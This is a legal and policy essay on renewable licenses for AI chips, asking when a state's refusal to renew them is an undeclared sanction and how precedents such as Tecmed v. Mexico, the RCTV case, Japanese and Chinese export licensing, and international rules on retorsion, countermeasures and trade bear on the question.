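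Four hypothetical cases show how licenses can stop for different reasons. In the first, an inspector visits a data center with 20,000 registered chips and counts only 19,400, so the agency stops licensing the missing 600 while it investigates. In the second, a country raises tariffs on cars from the issuing state. The country's data centers stop receiving licenses, and an official mentions to its ambassador that the licenses would probably resume if the tariffs came down. In the third, the agency's signing server fails, and no one in any country receives a license for three days. In the fourth, researchers discover that a common training method produces dangerous AI systems, and the agency stops renewing licenses for everyone, including data centers in its own country.

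| Refusal | Similar cases treated differently? | Reason outside the criteria? | Unrelated demand? | No compliance finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chips | No | No | No | None yet |
| Trade dispute | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Server failure | No | Yes, but nobody chose it | No | None |
| Pause for everyone | No | Depends on the treaty | No | None |

None of the four refusals rests on a compliance finding, so the lack of one doesn't by itself show that a refusal is a sanction. The issuer just has to justify the refusal on other grounds. The refusal over the trade dispute is the only clear sanction, and the strongest evidence for that is the remark to the ambassador. A sanction meant to change a government's behavior works only if the government knows what to change, so somebody usually has to tell it. But an issuer that just wants to slow a rival's AI development doesn't need to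 tell anyone.

Small changes to the facts would alter the other answers. Nonrenewal would look much more like punishment if the agency also refused to renew licenses for the 19,400 chips that the inspector found, if it kept the investigation open for a year without reaching a finding, or if another owner lost 600 chips and kept all its licenses. If the agency restored service to friendly countries first after the server failure, it would be imposing a selective delay, even though the failure was real.

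Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest making new export controls a listed ground for refusing renewal. If that ground were adopted and the issuing state imposed new controls on the country that raised tariffs, the trade dispute would be harder to recognize. The test would still detect the unequal treatment and the demand, but the issuer could claim to have followed the criteria exactly.

The universal pause is the hardest case because equal treatment can have very unequal effects. A country with many older chips that need no license would lose little, while a company three weeks from finishing a large training run might lose a great deal. An issuer that knew about the run could time the pause to interrupt it, and the test would probably not detect this without evidence of how the issuer chose the date.

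International law lets states do many unfriendly things to each other without announcing them, so calling something a sanction doesn't make it unlawful.

### What renewal records could show

An obvious first step in detecting undeclared sanctions is to compare refusal rates by owner and country, but these rates miss requests that the agency never answers. The records would therefore also have to include the date of every request and all the requests still pending. If operators in one country wait nine days on average, and operators of similar data centers elsewhere wait two, the agency should be able to explain why.

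The large number of licenses doesn't help much in detecting punishment. An agency that signs 20,000 files for one company every week is usually making one decision, and a country may have only a dozen companies to compare. Suppose the agency refuses 5% of operators in an ordinary year, and then refuses three of the twelve in one country. If refusals were random and independent, a country with twelve operators would have three or more refusals in only about 2% of years. But if the agency licenses twenty countries of that size, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one of them will have that many in a given year. The country may also have had more refusals because it lost more chips than the others.

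Timing is similarly ambiguous. The E3 notified the Security Council 51 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. This could look like last-minute pressure, but governments that wanted to give talks as long as possible would have chosen a similar date, because snapback takes 30 days and the option would have been lost soon after mid-September. If chip licenses are renewed weekly, every election, summit and tariff announcement falls within a few days of a renewal. A refusal just after a political quarrel therefore suggests punishment only if refusals are otherwise rare, or if they stop when the quarrel does.

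Some evidence will be secret. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations and probably to report what they find to the international body. An issuer could then have a legitimate reason to refuse a license but be unable to prove it without exposing an informant. The operator couldn't rebut evidence it had never seen, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the issuer had evidence or was only claiming to.

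Even a public vote may not reveal the voters' motives. When Russia and China vetoed the Iran panel's extension, Gulf News reports, Russia's ambassador said the resolution had no legal basis. The American deputy ambassador said the two states wanted to "stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". Either explanation, or both, could account for the vote. If a licensing agency left a renewal request unanswered, investigators would have no vote or speech to examine.

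## Permits refused, shortened or delayed in other fields

Governments used permits to pressure companies and each other long before anyone proposed licenses for AI chips. Some of the resulting disputes reached judges who could question officials and read their letters. The two most useful rulings concern a landfill in Mexico and a television channel in Venezuela. In both, the government let a permit expire, gave a reason that looked lawful, and lost the case. Disputes between states over export permits are closer to what an AI treaty might produce, but most ended without a ruling on motives.

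### A landfill permit in Mexico

In February 1996 the Spanish company Tecmed won an auction for a hazardous-waste landfill outside Hermosillo in Sonora, Mexico, which it ran through a subsidiary called Cytrar. The landfill had a federal operating permit with no end date. Tecmed asked the National Ecology Institute, the agency that issued such permits, to put it in Cytrar's name. According to the arbitral award, published by ICSID (the World Bank's center for investment disputes), the agency wrote that it had registered Cytrar, then asked for its letter back and sent an almost identical one with the same date and a new permit attached. The new permit lasted one year. At first the company could have it extended, but from November 1997 it needed a new permit every year.

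A former head of the responsible department told the tribunal that the agency preferred annual permits because refusing to renew a permit was much easier than revoking it. "Revocation of permits is a very complicated procedure," he said. To end a permit early, a separate agency, the environmental prosecutor, had to open a case and hear the company's defense. The agency had therefore deliberately switched to permits that it could let expire.

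Cytrar's permit expired on 19 November 1998. Six days later the agency refused to renew it and told the company to plan the site's closure. Its official reasons were permit breaches, including filling one section of the landfill well beyond its limit, storing liquid and infectious waste, and using the site as a transfer station without authorization.

The tribunal accepted that Cytrar had broken the permit's conditions, but not that this was the main reason for the refusal. The environmental prosecutor had looked at breaches the agency relied on and imposed only fines. In one decision, the prosecutor wrote that the breaches did not justify canceling or suspending the permit and had no effect on public health.

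There was also direct evidence of a political reason for the refusal. Residents had been protesting since 1997, mainly because Cytrar was trucking in contaminated soil from an abandoned lead-recycling plant. Four weeks before the permit expired, the agency wrote to Cytrar that "there are political issues that have to be taken into account" in deciding on renewal. It consulted the mayor and the state governor, who both wanted the landfill moved, although neither had authority over hazardous waste. The official who signed the refusal testified that the local authorities believed the company would not fully commit to moving as long as she kept renewing its permit.

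The agency's remedy also didn't fit its reasons. It closed the site to every operator, including one that might have followed the rules. Meanwhile, the authorities were planning for Cytrar to run a larger landfill elsewhere, which they would hardly have done if they thought it was dangerous.

Tecmed brought its claim under the investment treaty between Spain and Mexico. The tribunal first examined the refusal's effect on the investment, and held that this matters more than the government's intention. The loss was total, because nobody could reopen the landfill and nobody was likely to buy land full of hazardous waste for another purpose. A newer regulation required landfills to be at least 25 kilometers from any town of more than 10,000 people, and this one was eight kilometers from Hermosillo. The regulation hadn't applied to the old site, but it did once the permit was gone.

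The tribunal then asked whether this burden was proportionate to the public interest that Mexico said it was protecting. Mexico cited health, the environment and the need to respond to the protests. Its own authorities, however, had repeatedly found no danger to health. The tribunal also considered the size of the protests. The two demonstrations it cited had drawn about 200 and 400 people in a city of almost a million, and no more than 40 people had taken part in the blockades.

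Mexico compared its position to Italy's in *ELSI*, an earlier case in which the mayor of Palermo had requisitioned an American-owned factory. The tribunal rejected the comparison. The factory's owners had themselves decided to close it, about a thousand people were losing their jobs, and earthquakes had struck the area a few months earlier. In Hermosillo there was no emergency, and the protests were mostly about things Cytrar hadn't decided, such as the landfill's location. The company had also agreed to move and to pay much of the cost. The tribunal concluded that closing the site without compensation was an expropriation.

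Mexico had argued that renewal was at the agency's discretion. The tribunal answered that a one-year permit did not reduce the company's legitimate expectations to one year. Tecmed had bought a landfill with a projected life of ten years, according to an official environmental study, and the agency knew that the company could not recover its money sooner. Someone who buys AI chips expecting to use them for several years, but receives licenses that last a week, could make the same argument.

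The tribunal also found that the agency's handling of the renewal breached the treaty's promise of fair and equitable treatment. Cytrar wrote to the agency in July 1998 about keeping the site going until a new site was ready. The agency took three months to answer, and its answer didn't mention any violations that might endanger the permit. It raised the violations on 13 November, six days before the permit expired, when there was no longer time to fix them. The tribunal also objected that the agency had used the refusal to pressure Cytrar into moving, which the tribunal considered a form of coercion. It did not have to find bad faith to reach these conclusions.

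The tribunal issued its award in 2003, more than four years after the refusal. It ordered Mexico to pay compensation, with interest from the date of the refusal, according to IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2018). Tecmed had asked for permits to reopen the landfill only as an alternative to damages.

### A broadcasting concession in Venezuela

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV) had been on the air since 1953 and had the largest television audience in Venezuela. A 1987 decree gave broadcasters 20-year concessions. For existing stations the term started on the date of the decree, so RCTV's concession expired on 27 May 2007. Stations that had obeyed the law were to have "preference" for another 20-year term. A new telecommunications law in 2000 also required broadcasters to convert their concessions to a new legal form, and RCTV applied in June 2002. The regulator was supposed to complete these conversions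 within two years of the law's publication, but did not reply to RCTV until March 2007.

The telecommunications minister, who also ran the regulator, wrote back that the state would keep RCTV's frequency for a new public channel, which he said would open the airwaves to a wider range of views. Because the concession was simply expiring, he said, the decision was not a penalty and the government didn't need to hold proceedings.

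RCTV's executives and journalists said the real reason was the channel's criticism of President Hugo Chávez. A coup removed him for two days in April 2002, and private channels, including RCTV, gave little coverage to his supporters. In the following years, he repeatedly warned on television that hostile channels could lose their concessions. On 28 December 2006, three months before the minister's letter, he told the armed forces, "There'll be no new concession for that coup-supporting television channel", and said the decision was already being drafted. The government then put up posters and published a book to justify the decision, mostly citing RCTV's conduct.

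The case went to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which first rejected much of the argument against the government. It found that RCTV's preference over other applicants did not entitle it to automatic renewal, and that no rule of international law obliged states to renew broadcasting concessions. It also considered a wider range of voices on television a legitimate and even necessary aim. If the minister's letter had been the only evidence, Venezuela would probably have won on this point.

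The court therefore had to decide whether the stated aim was the real one. It presumed that officials act lawfully unless the other side proves otherwise, though circumstantial evidence can be enough. It then considered the officials' statements together. A single angry remark by a president would not have violated the American Convention on Human Rights, but several officials had said much the same thing over the same years, and more often as the expiry date approached. Their announcements also showed that the government had decided well before the minister wrote his letter.

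The court then compared the reasons officials had given. Only one of the official statements in evidence mentioned a wider range of voices, while most of the others were about RCTV's editorial line or its alleged misconduct. The government told the court about fines and other proceedings against the channel, but the minister's letter had expressly said that the decision did not result from any sanction. There was also no proof of any proceedings over RCTV's conduct during the coup. At the hearing the government denied any political reason and offered a further explanation, that RCTV's frequency reached further and needed cheaper equipment.

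The court concluded that the government had given its official reason only to make the decision look legal. It found that the state had committed a misuse of power, using a lawful authority for a purpose the law did not allow, and had indirectly restricted freedom of expression.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case to the court, supported much the same conclusion by pointing out that another television station in an identical technical and legal position had its license renewed. It argued that once there were signs of different treatment because of political opinions, the state had to justify the difference. This kind of evidence can help detect an undeclared sanction even when officials have said nothing, but it requires a comparable station whose renewal falls due at about the same time, which RCTV happened to have.

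RCTV had been off the air for eight years when the Inter-American Court ruled in June 2015. Two days before the concession expired, Venezuela's Supreme Court had given the new public channel temporary use of RCTV's transmitters and other equipment. The Inter-American Court ordered the state to re-establish the concession and return the assets (Reuters, *Rights court tells Venezuela to restore opposition TV*, 2015). The order had little practical effect because Venezuela's Supreme Court called it "unenforceable" (Martín, *Court Rules TV Network Shut Down by Chávez Must Be Reinstated*, 2015).

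### Japan's export licenses for South Korea

In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea, without banning them. South Korean companies needed these products to make chips and displays. Japanese exporters had been able to use a general license that covered repeated shipments for up to three years. From 4 July 2019 they had to apply for a license for each contract, and the review could take about 90 days.

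Japan's trade ministry gave two official reasons. It said that trust between the two governments, including over export controls, had broken down, and that companies had handled some sensitive exports to South Korea inadequately. Japanese officials added that South Korea had not held the usual talks on export controls for about three years. Japan was, by their account, only withdrawing a privilege that most countries never had.

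South Korea's government called the measure retaliation. Eight months earlier, its Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. The best evidence for the South Korean account came from Japan's trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, who mentioned when explaining the measure on Twitter on 3 July that Seoul had not offered a satisfactory solution to the forced-labor dispute before that June's G20 summit. Real security concerns could still have influenced the decision alongside the dispute, much as both real breaches and local politics did in Hermosillo.

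No one ever ruled on Japan's measure. South Korea began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in September 2019 (DS590) and suspended it that November for talks with Japan. It revived the case in 2020, and the WTO agreed that July to establish a panel, but no panelists were appointed. Japan did issue licenses, the first in August 2019, so its measure worked mainly through delay and uncertainty.

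The dispute ended in March 2023. On 6 March South Korea announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the forced laborers, and said it would pause the WTO case. On 23 March Japan restored the easier licensing for the three products, and South Korea withdrew its complaint. The timing was unlikely to be a coincidence, but Japan never had to admit a connection. A settlement like this restores trade without establishing why the licensing was tightened.

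### China's licenses for rare earths

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for magnets containing them. Rare earths are metals used in small amounts in electric motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply. The commerce ministry had up to 45 working days to decide on each application.

The ministry said the licenses protected national security and helped China meet its obligations to prevent the spread of weapons. Some of these materials do have military uses. But President Trump had announced new tariffs on Chinese and other goods two days earlier, and China announced retaliatory tariffs on the same day as the licenses.

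The requirement applied to exports to every country, not only the United States. In early June the European car-parts association CLEPA said that the Chinese authorities had granted only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications made since April, and that some European production lines had shut down. Chinese customs figures showed that magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Some of the delay may have been unintentional, because the ministry suddenly had hundreds of applications to read. Magnet exports more than doubled in June, after American and Chinese negotiators had met in London. A political decision explains that recovery more easily than a backlog that happened to clear at the same time.

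Again, governments bargained over the licenses and no court assessed the reasons for them. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month. The April requirement stayed in place. By December China had begun to give some exporters general licenses, which cover many shipments to the same customer. These made it easier for those customers to get supplies, but they also gave the ministry a new favor to grant or withhold.

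### Annual approvals for Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory chip makers, have factories in China that depend on American equipment. In 2023 the United States gave those factories standing permission, with no end date, to import it under a status called validated end user. On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year.

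The department's stated reason was that the arrangement was a loophole. Foreign companies could supply their Chinese factories without individual licenses, which most American competitors could not do. The department said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not equipment for expanding them or upgrading their technology. That is a plausible purpose for an export control, and a standing permission was poorly suited to it.

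The evidence for an additional motive is thin. The announcement came four days after South Korea's president visited the White House, while the two governments were still arguing over tariffs and a promised South Korean investment of $350 billion. The change gave Washington something to offer, but no official is known to have tied the factories to the investment, and the Commerce Department had complained about the arrangement itself.

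At the end of December 2025, just before the standing permission lapsed, the United States approved the two companies' equipment imports for 2026. Neither company lost its supplies, so there was nothing for a court to compensate. But they lost the ability to plan, because a company choosing factory equipment has to think several years ahead, and their imports in 2027 depend on a further decision. As in Hermosillo, a government replaced an open-ended permission with one it could decline to renew, but the United States did so openly and explained why.

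The United States has required payment for permission to export AI chips themselves. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the sales. Rules issued in January 2026 provided for case-by-case review of applications, limited the volume, and required testing in the United States, where a new 25% tariff applied to the chips in transit. The payment has no obvious connection with whether a customer is a security risk. Trump announced this condition, so nobody has to infer it from anyone's conduct. But the permission covers only export, and an H200 needs no further permission to keep running once it reaches its buyer.

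### How much evidence a motive takes

The two rulings depended heavily on what officials had said about their reasons. Chávez explained his decision on television for years, and the Mexican official wrote about "political issues" in a letter to the company. An issuer of chip licenses that had read these cases would tell its staff to say less about why it refuses renewals. If the government had stayed silent, the Inter-American Court would have had little evidence except the comparison with the station whose concession was renewed.

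The *Tecmed* tribunal's method would work better when an agency does not disclose its motives. The tribunal compared the faults the agency had listed with the damage it had done. A claimant can make that comparison without knowing what officials were thinking, but only if the agency lists faults. The Mexican agency gave reasons because Mexican law required it to. If it had let the permit lapse without explanation, the tribunal could still have measured the loss, but it would have had no official reason to compare with the prosecutor's findings. A duty to give written reasons before a chip license expires would therefore make motives much easier to prove, even if the reasons were sometimes false, because false reasons tend to change over time, as Venezuela's did.

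It is less clear who could bring such a case. Tecmed was challenging Mexico, where it had invested. A company with a data center in its own country and licenses from a foreign agency has probably not invested in the agency's country, so an investment treaty may not help it. The Venezuelan claimants were individuals, and the court said it was not deciding on RCTV's rights as a company. States have their own procedures, but South Korea's complaint shows that a government may have little interest in a ruling once it can get the goods back by negotiating. A smaller state with less to offer in negotiations might want a ruling more but would find it harder to wait for one.

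The larger problem is that these disputes took years, while the chip licenses in the earlier example last less than eight days. Tecmed waited more than four years for its award, RCTV's staff waited eight years for theirs, and South Korea's dispute lasted three years and eight months.

The companies in these cases also had some leeway that a data center would lack. The Mexican refusal let Cytrar keep filling the space it had already prepared. South Korean chipmakers could use up their stocks of chemicals and look for other suppliers, and the factories in China could run the machines they already had. RCTV's transmitters still worked the day after its concession expired, which is why the new public channel wanted them. In every case the permit controlled what people were allowed to do, and the equipment did not stop working when the permit ran out.

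## When international law permits nonrenewal

A state that refuses to renew another country's chip licenses breaks international law only if it was obliged to renew them. Otherwise, it can usually refuse for any reason, including spite.

The best-known authority is *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's government. It also stopped its aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% in 1983, and banned all trade with the country on 1 May 1985. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit", unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it to (ICJ, 1986).

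Nicaragua and the United States did have a treaty of friendship and commerce, dating from 1956, and the International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to three that the embargo broke it. The treaty gave Nicaraguan ships access to American ports and could end only after a year's written notice, which the United States had given on the day it announced the embargo. The Court found that the sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. The aid was voluntary, and the American law authorizing it made it conditional on the President's opinion of Nicaragua's conduct, as Nicaragua must have known.

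Chip licenses could resemble either Nicaragua's aid or its shipping rights. If the issuing state's law lets officials decide whether to renew, and the buyer knew this, the buyer is in much the same position as Nicaragua was with the aid. If a treaty promises that countries may run their chips as long as they respect a limit on training, cutting them off without warning looks more like the embargo.

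A state can also bind itself by a public promise. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, cites France's declaration that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A president who publicly guaranteed licenses to win foreign buyers might create a similar obligation. A sales contract normally binds only the company and its customer, but an investment treaty can protect a permit holder, as one protected Tecmed.

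An issuer that owes a renewal can break its obligation by doing nothing. Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a wrongful act can consist of "an action or omission". The Draft Articles are not a treaty, but they are the main statement of the general rules on state responsibility, and courts often rely on them.

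### When the issuer owes nothing

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures*, part of its commentary on the Articles, gives embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. Such acts fall outside the rules on countermeasures "whatever their motivation". According to Oxford University Press's notes for a law textbook, retorsion doesn't depend on an earlier breach by anyone.

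The refusal over car tariffs in the earlier example was a sanction, but it was lawful if the issuer owed the other country no licenses. In that case, the issuer could have stated its reason publicly, and it didn't need a compliance finding or any prior warning.

### When the issuer owes a renewal

A countermeasure is an act that would otherwise breach an obligation, but the law excuses it as a proportionate response to another state's earlier breach. Article 22 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility provides the excuse, and Articles 49 to 54 set its conditions. An issuer that is obliged to renew a license must meet all of these conditions to withhold renewal as a countermeasure.

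The other state must first have broken an obligation. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that only rules that a state has accepted can limit its armaments. By the same reasoning, a country that has signed no agreement on AI presumably breaks no rule by training a powerful system, even if this alarms its neighbors.

Even under a treaty, the breach has to be the state's own. The Commission's general principle is that purely private conduct is not an act of the state, so a company that hides 600 chips from an inspector does not by itself put the state in breach. The issuer would have to show that the government helped the company or failed in a duty of its own, such as keeping track of the chips on its territory, which a treaty could easily require.

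The issuer can act without a compliance finding, but the Commission says it then "acts at its peril". If a tribunal later decides that there was no breach, the issuer will itself have committed one. That ruling would be of limited help to a data center that had stood idle in the meantime.

Generally, only the state injured by a breach may take countermeasures, which also limits nonrenewal. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that the United States could not take countermeasures on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbors, even if Nicaragua had wronged them. The Commission later called the practice of countermeasures by uninjured states "embryonic", and Article 54 leaves open what those states may do. This limit would be less of an obstacle under a treaty to pause frontier training, because Article 42 treats every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, as secret training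 by one of them might.

Under Article 49, nonrenewal must aim to make the other state stop its breach and repair the damage, not to punish it. An issuer that wants to slow a rival's AI program fails this condition even if the rival cheated. An issuer that says nothing will also struggle to meet the condition, because a government can hardly respond to a demand it has never received.

A silent lapse fails the notice requirement in Article 52. The injured state must call on the other to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. In its draft commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) accepts that the time between notice and action may be short, and that the demand and the announcement may go out together. An issuer could therefore meet this condition with one letter, even on a weekly renewal cycle. A state may skip the announcement and the offer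 when it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights. The Commission was thinking of a government that might empty its foreign bank accounts, but one days from finishing a prohibited training run presents a similar problem. The injured state must still demand compliance first, so even an urgent refusal can't be entirely silent.

The refusal must also be proportionate. Two cases show how judges assess this:

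- France stopped an American airline from switching aircraft in London on its way from the west coast of the United States to Paris. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal found the response not clearly disproportionate, although it was harsher, because the dispute also raised a question of principle about American air transport policy.
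- Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river. In 1997 the ICJ held that Hungary had broken their treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that belonged to both.

If a state has hidden 600 chips, an issuer could probably justify refusing licenses for 600 others. Stopping all 20,000 chips in a data center would be much harder to defend, unless the hidden chips were being used to train a dangerous model. The Commission considers the importance of the interest at stake as well as the size of the injury.

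Finally, the issuer should, as far as possible, choose a measure it can reverse. It can start signing licenses again at any time. The data center's lost time is permanent, but the Commission accepts that some effects of a countermeasure will outlast it. The Commission also warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, so the issuer should, if it can, let the data center save the progress of a training run before the chips stop. The issuer must resume signing once the other state complies. It must also resume if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the other state obstructs the proceedings.

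Under Article 50, a countermeasure may not affect the protection of fundamental human rights, which could matter if the chips run a hospital's systems. The issuer must also continue to honor any applicable dispute procedure, so if the treaty provides for arbitration, the issuer can't refuse to arbitrate in retaliation.

### Suspending the treaty

A state can also respond to a breach by suspending the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows this after a "material breach", such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the innocent party may suspend or end it. If it has more, the innocent parties may do either by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the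 breach radically changes every party's position.

An issuer taking a countermeasure still owes the license but has a legal excuse for withholding it, while an issuer that has validly suspended the treaty doesn't owe the license until the suspension ends. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains no proportionality test, which makes suspension attractive to a state that wants to stop every chip at once.

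But suspension is slow. Under Article 65, the state must notify the other parties of what it proposes and why, then normally wait at least three months for objections, though the wait can be shorter in cases of special urgency. In three months, a data center with weekly licenses needs about thirteen renewals, and the issuer must still grant all of them. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement. A treaty could set a faster procedure, but an issuer does not suspend its obligations merely by ceasing to sign renewals.

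### When a company or a treaty body signs

A government might prefer to let a chipmaker sign the licenses so that any refusal looks like a business decision, but the refusal can still count as the state's act. Under the Articles, it does if national law has given the company governmental authority to issue licenses (Article 5), or if the company refuses on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8).

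A quiet phone call from a ministry would be enough to make the state responsible under Article 8, but it would be hard to prove. Under Article 11, the state also becomes responsible if it later adopts the refusal as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ found that Ayatollah Khomeini's decision to maintain the occupation turned it into an act of the Iranian state. Ordinary approval is not enough, so a minister who called the chipmaker's decision wise would probably not make the state responsible for it.

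However, a state that has promised renewals can't escape that obligation by giving a company the licensing key. In the Tehran case, Iran was responsible even for the period before it endorsed the occupation of the embassy, because it had failed to protect the embassy. Similarly, a state that owes licenses and lets its chipmaker withhold them may breach its own obligation by failing to act.

The 2001 Articles don't cover decisions by international organizations, even when member states control them. The International Law Commission (2011) wrote separate articles for those decisions. Under the 2011 articles, an organization may take countermeasures against a member for breaking the organization's rules only if those rules provide for countermeasures. A treaty body therefore needs an explicit power to withhold a license it owes a member.

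A member of an international organization can still be responsible for its own vote. Greece had promised not to object to its neighbor, now called North Macedonia, joining international organizations unless it joined under a disputed name. In 2008 NATO, which decides by consensus, did not invite the country to join. Greece argued that this was NATO's decision. In 2011 the ICJ considered only Greece's conduct and found that its objection broke the promise. The Court also rejected Greece's claim that the objection was a countermeasure, because the only breach by North Macedonia it could establish had ended in 2004. A state that blocks a license inside a treaty body could lose in the same way if it had promised to support renewals and someone could show how it voted.

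### Discretion and good faith

Even if a treaty said only that the issuer "may" renew, the issuer would still have to perform the treaty in good faith under general treaty law.

France relied on this kind of discretion in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). It had refused to give Djibouti a criminal case file, under a treaty that let a state refuse if it considered that handing something over would harm its essential interests. The ICJ held that France had very wide discretion but had to use it in good faith, and it accepted France's reason that the file contained intelligence material. France still lost on another point, because a separate clause required it to give reasons for a refusal and it had not given them to Djibouti.

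Good faith would probably rule out withholding chip license renewals on a pretext, such as citing safety to win a dispute over cars. It wouldn't rule out withholding them because of an honest mistake or an overcautious official. The country without licenses would also have to prove the pretext, and good faith alone might not entitle it to an explanation. Djibouti won because its treaty contained a duty to give reasons, one of several terms that drafters could add.

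### Trade law

Most states likely to buy or sell AI chips belong to the WTO. Article XI:1 of the GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, prohibits export restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges, expressly including those imposed through export licenses.

The GATT's ban on export restrictions clearly covers a refusal to let chips leave the country. It is less clear whether the ban covers a refusal to renew the licenses that keep chips running, because the chips have already been exported and a license file is not obviously a product. A complainant could argue that a state restricts exports of ordinary chips if it allows only chips with expiring licenses to leave. No WTO panel is known to have ruled on anything similar.

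The closest decision on discretion is *China – Raw Materials*, which the United States, the European Union and Mexico brought over minerals including bauxite, magnesium and zinc. Mayer Brown (2011) reports that the panel found in 2011 that China did not break Article XI:1 merely by requiring a license for goods under export restrictions. The panel objected that Chinese agencies could demand unspecified further documents, which left exporters unsure whether they would qualify. That reasoning would count against an issuer with no fixed criteria. Its authority is weak, though, because the WTO's Appellate Body set aside the licensing findings in 2012 on a procedural ground, that the complainants had not presented those claims clearly enough.

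An issuer that violated Article XI would probably invoke the security exception in Article XXI. That article, reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including supplying a military establishment and a "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

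The 1956 treaty in *Nicaragua* excepted measures "necessary" for security, without the words "it considers", so the ICJ judged necessity for itself. It found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, unchanged for four years, had become a threat in May 1985. A GATT (1986) panel examined the same embargo, but its terms of reference, written specially for that case, prevented it from judging the American reasons.

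A WTO panel first interpreted the security exception in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), according to the American Journal of International Law's note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed. As Mayer Brown (2019) explains, it let Russia judge what was necessary, subject to good faith. In practice, good faith required only that the measures not be "implausible" as protection for the security interests Russia claimed.

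Russia won easily, although it had described the emergency only vaguely. The panel found the description "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was very close to war, the Canadian Bar Association reports. *Separating the Political from the Economic* argues that Russia also had obvious economic motives, and treats it as an open question whether a state further from war would have to show more. Later panels were stricter about what counts as an emergency. In 2022 they held that worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminum was not one, and so did not excuse American tariffs. The United States maintains that each state is the only judge of its own security. It appealed, but the Appellate Body no longer had any members to hear the case.

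An issuer would have a good chance under this exception if it refused licenses after finding a secret military data center, but not if it refused them over car tariffs. Ordinary rivalry in AI may not be enough of an emergency either.

Enforcing an AI treaty wouldn't by itself excuse nonrenewal. Mexico once taxed soft drinks to push the United States to honor the North American trade agreement, and defended the tax under a GATT exception for measures that "secure compliance" with laws. A panel held in 2005 that this exception covers a state's enforcement of domestic rules, not pressure on another state to meet its international obligations. WTO members also need the WTO's permission before they retaliate for breaches of WTO agreements.

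### Whether economic coercion is unlawful in itself

Some governments, particularly in developing countries, argue that a state may not use economic pressure to control another's policies, even if each measure would be lawful alone. They rely mainly on the UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Nicaragua made this argument in 1986, conceding that some of the American measures were not unlawful in themselves but arguing that together they systematically violated the rule against intervening in other states' affairs.

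The ICJ rejected the argument in a single sentence, without giving reasons. That ruling is the strongest authority against the argument, along with the fact that governments impose economic sanctions so often that it is difficult to infer a general rule prohibiting them. The Declaration is not a treaty.

The ruling may not settle the matter for chips. The Court addressed only the kind of economic action Nicaragua had complained about, a loss of aid and trade. In the same judgment it described intervention as coercion over matters a state may decide freely, and tariffs on cars are such a matter. An expiring license also lets the issuer stop machines the other country has already paid for, which is closer to disabling its equipment than to closing a market. The issuer would answer that it sent nothing across the border and that the buyer knew how the chips worked. The issuer probably has the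 better case under current law, but a state whose hospitals or banks depended on the chips would have a more sympathetic case than Nicaragua had over sugar.

### Three issuers

"Unilateral sanction" is an imprecise legal term. The Commission calls the word "sanction" itself imprecise and notes that people often use it for action by a group of states or an international organization. A lawyer would ask whether the refusal to renew was retorsion, a countermeasure or a breach.

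Suppose a national agency issues AI chip licenses to a country with which its government has no relevant treaty. If the agency punishes that country by refusing to renew them, "unilateral sanction" is an accurate political description. Legally, the refusal is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, unless trade law or a public promise obliged the agency to renew. The other government can protest and retaliate with unfriendly acts of its own, but it probably has no legal claim.

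The legal position is less certain if the two states have a treaty that limits AI training and requires licensed chips but does not mention renewal. The issuer will argue that it is therefore free to refuse renewal. The other state will answer that it gave up unlicensed chips in exchange for the use of licensed ones, so the treaty makes no sense unless a state that complies gets its renewals. If *Nicaragua* is a guide, a court might accept that argument against a complete cutoff but not against shorter licenses or moderate delays, much as the ICJ condemned the embargo but tolerated the sugar cut. It would again be fair to call a complete cutoff a "unilateral sanction" in the political sense, but legally it would be a breach, or a countermeasure if the other state had breached the treaty first and the issuer met the conditions, including notice.

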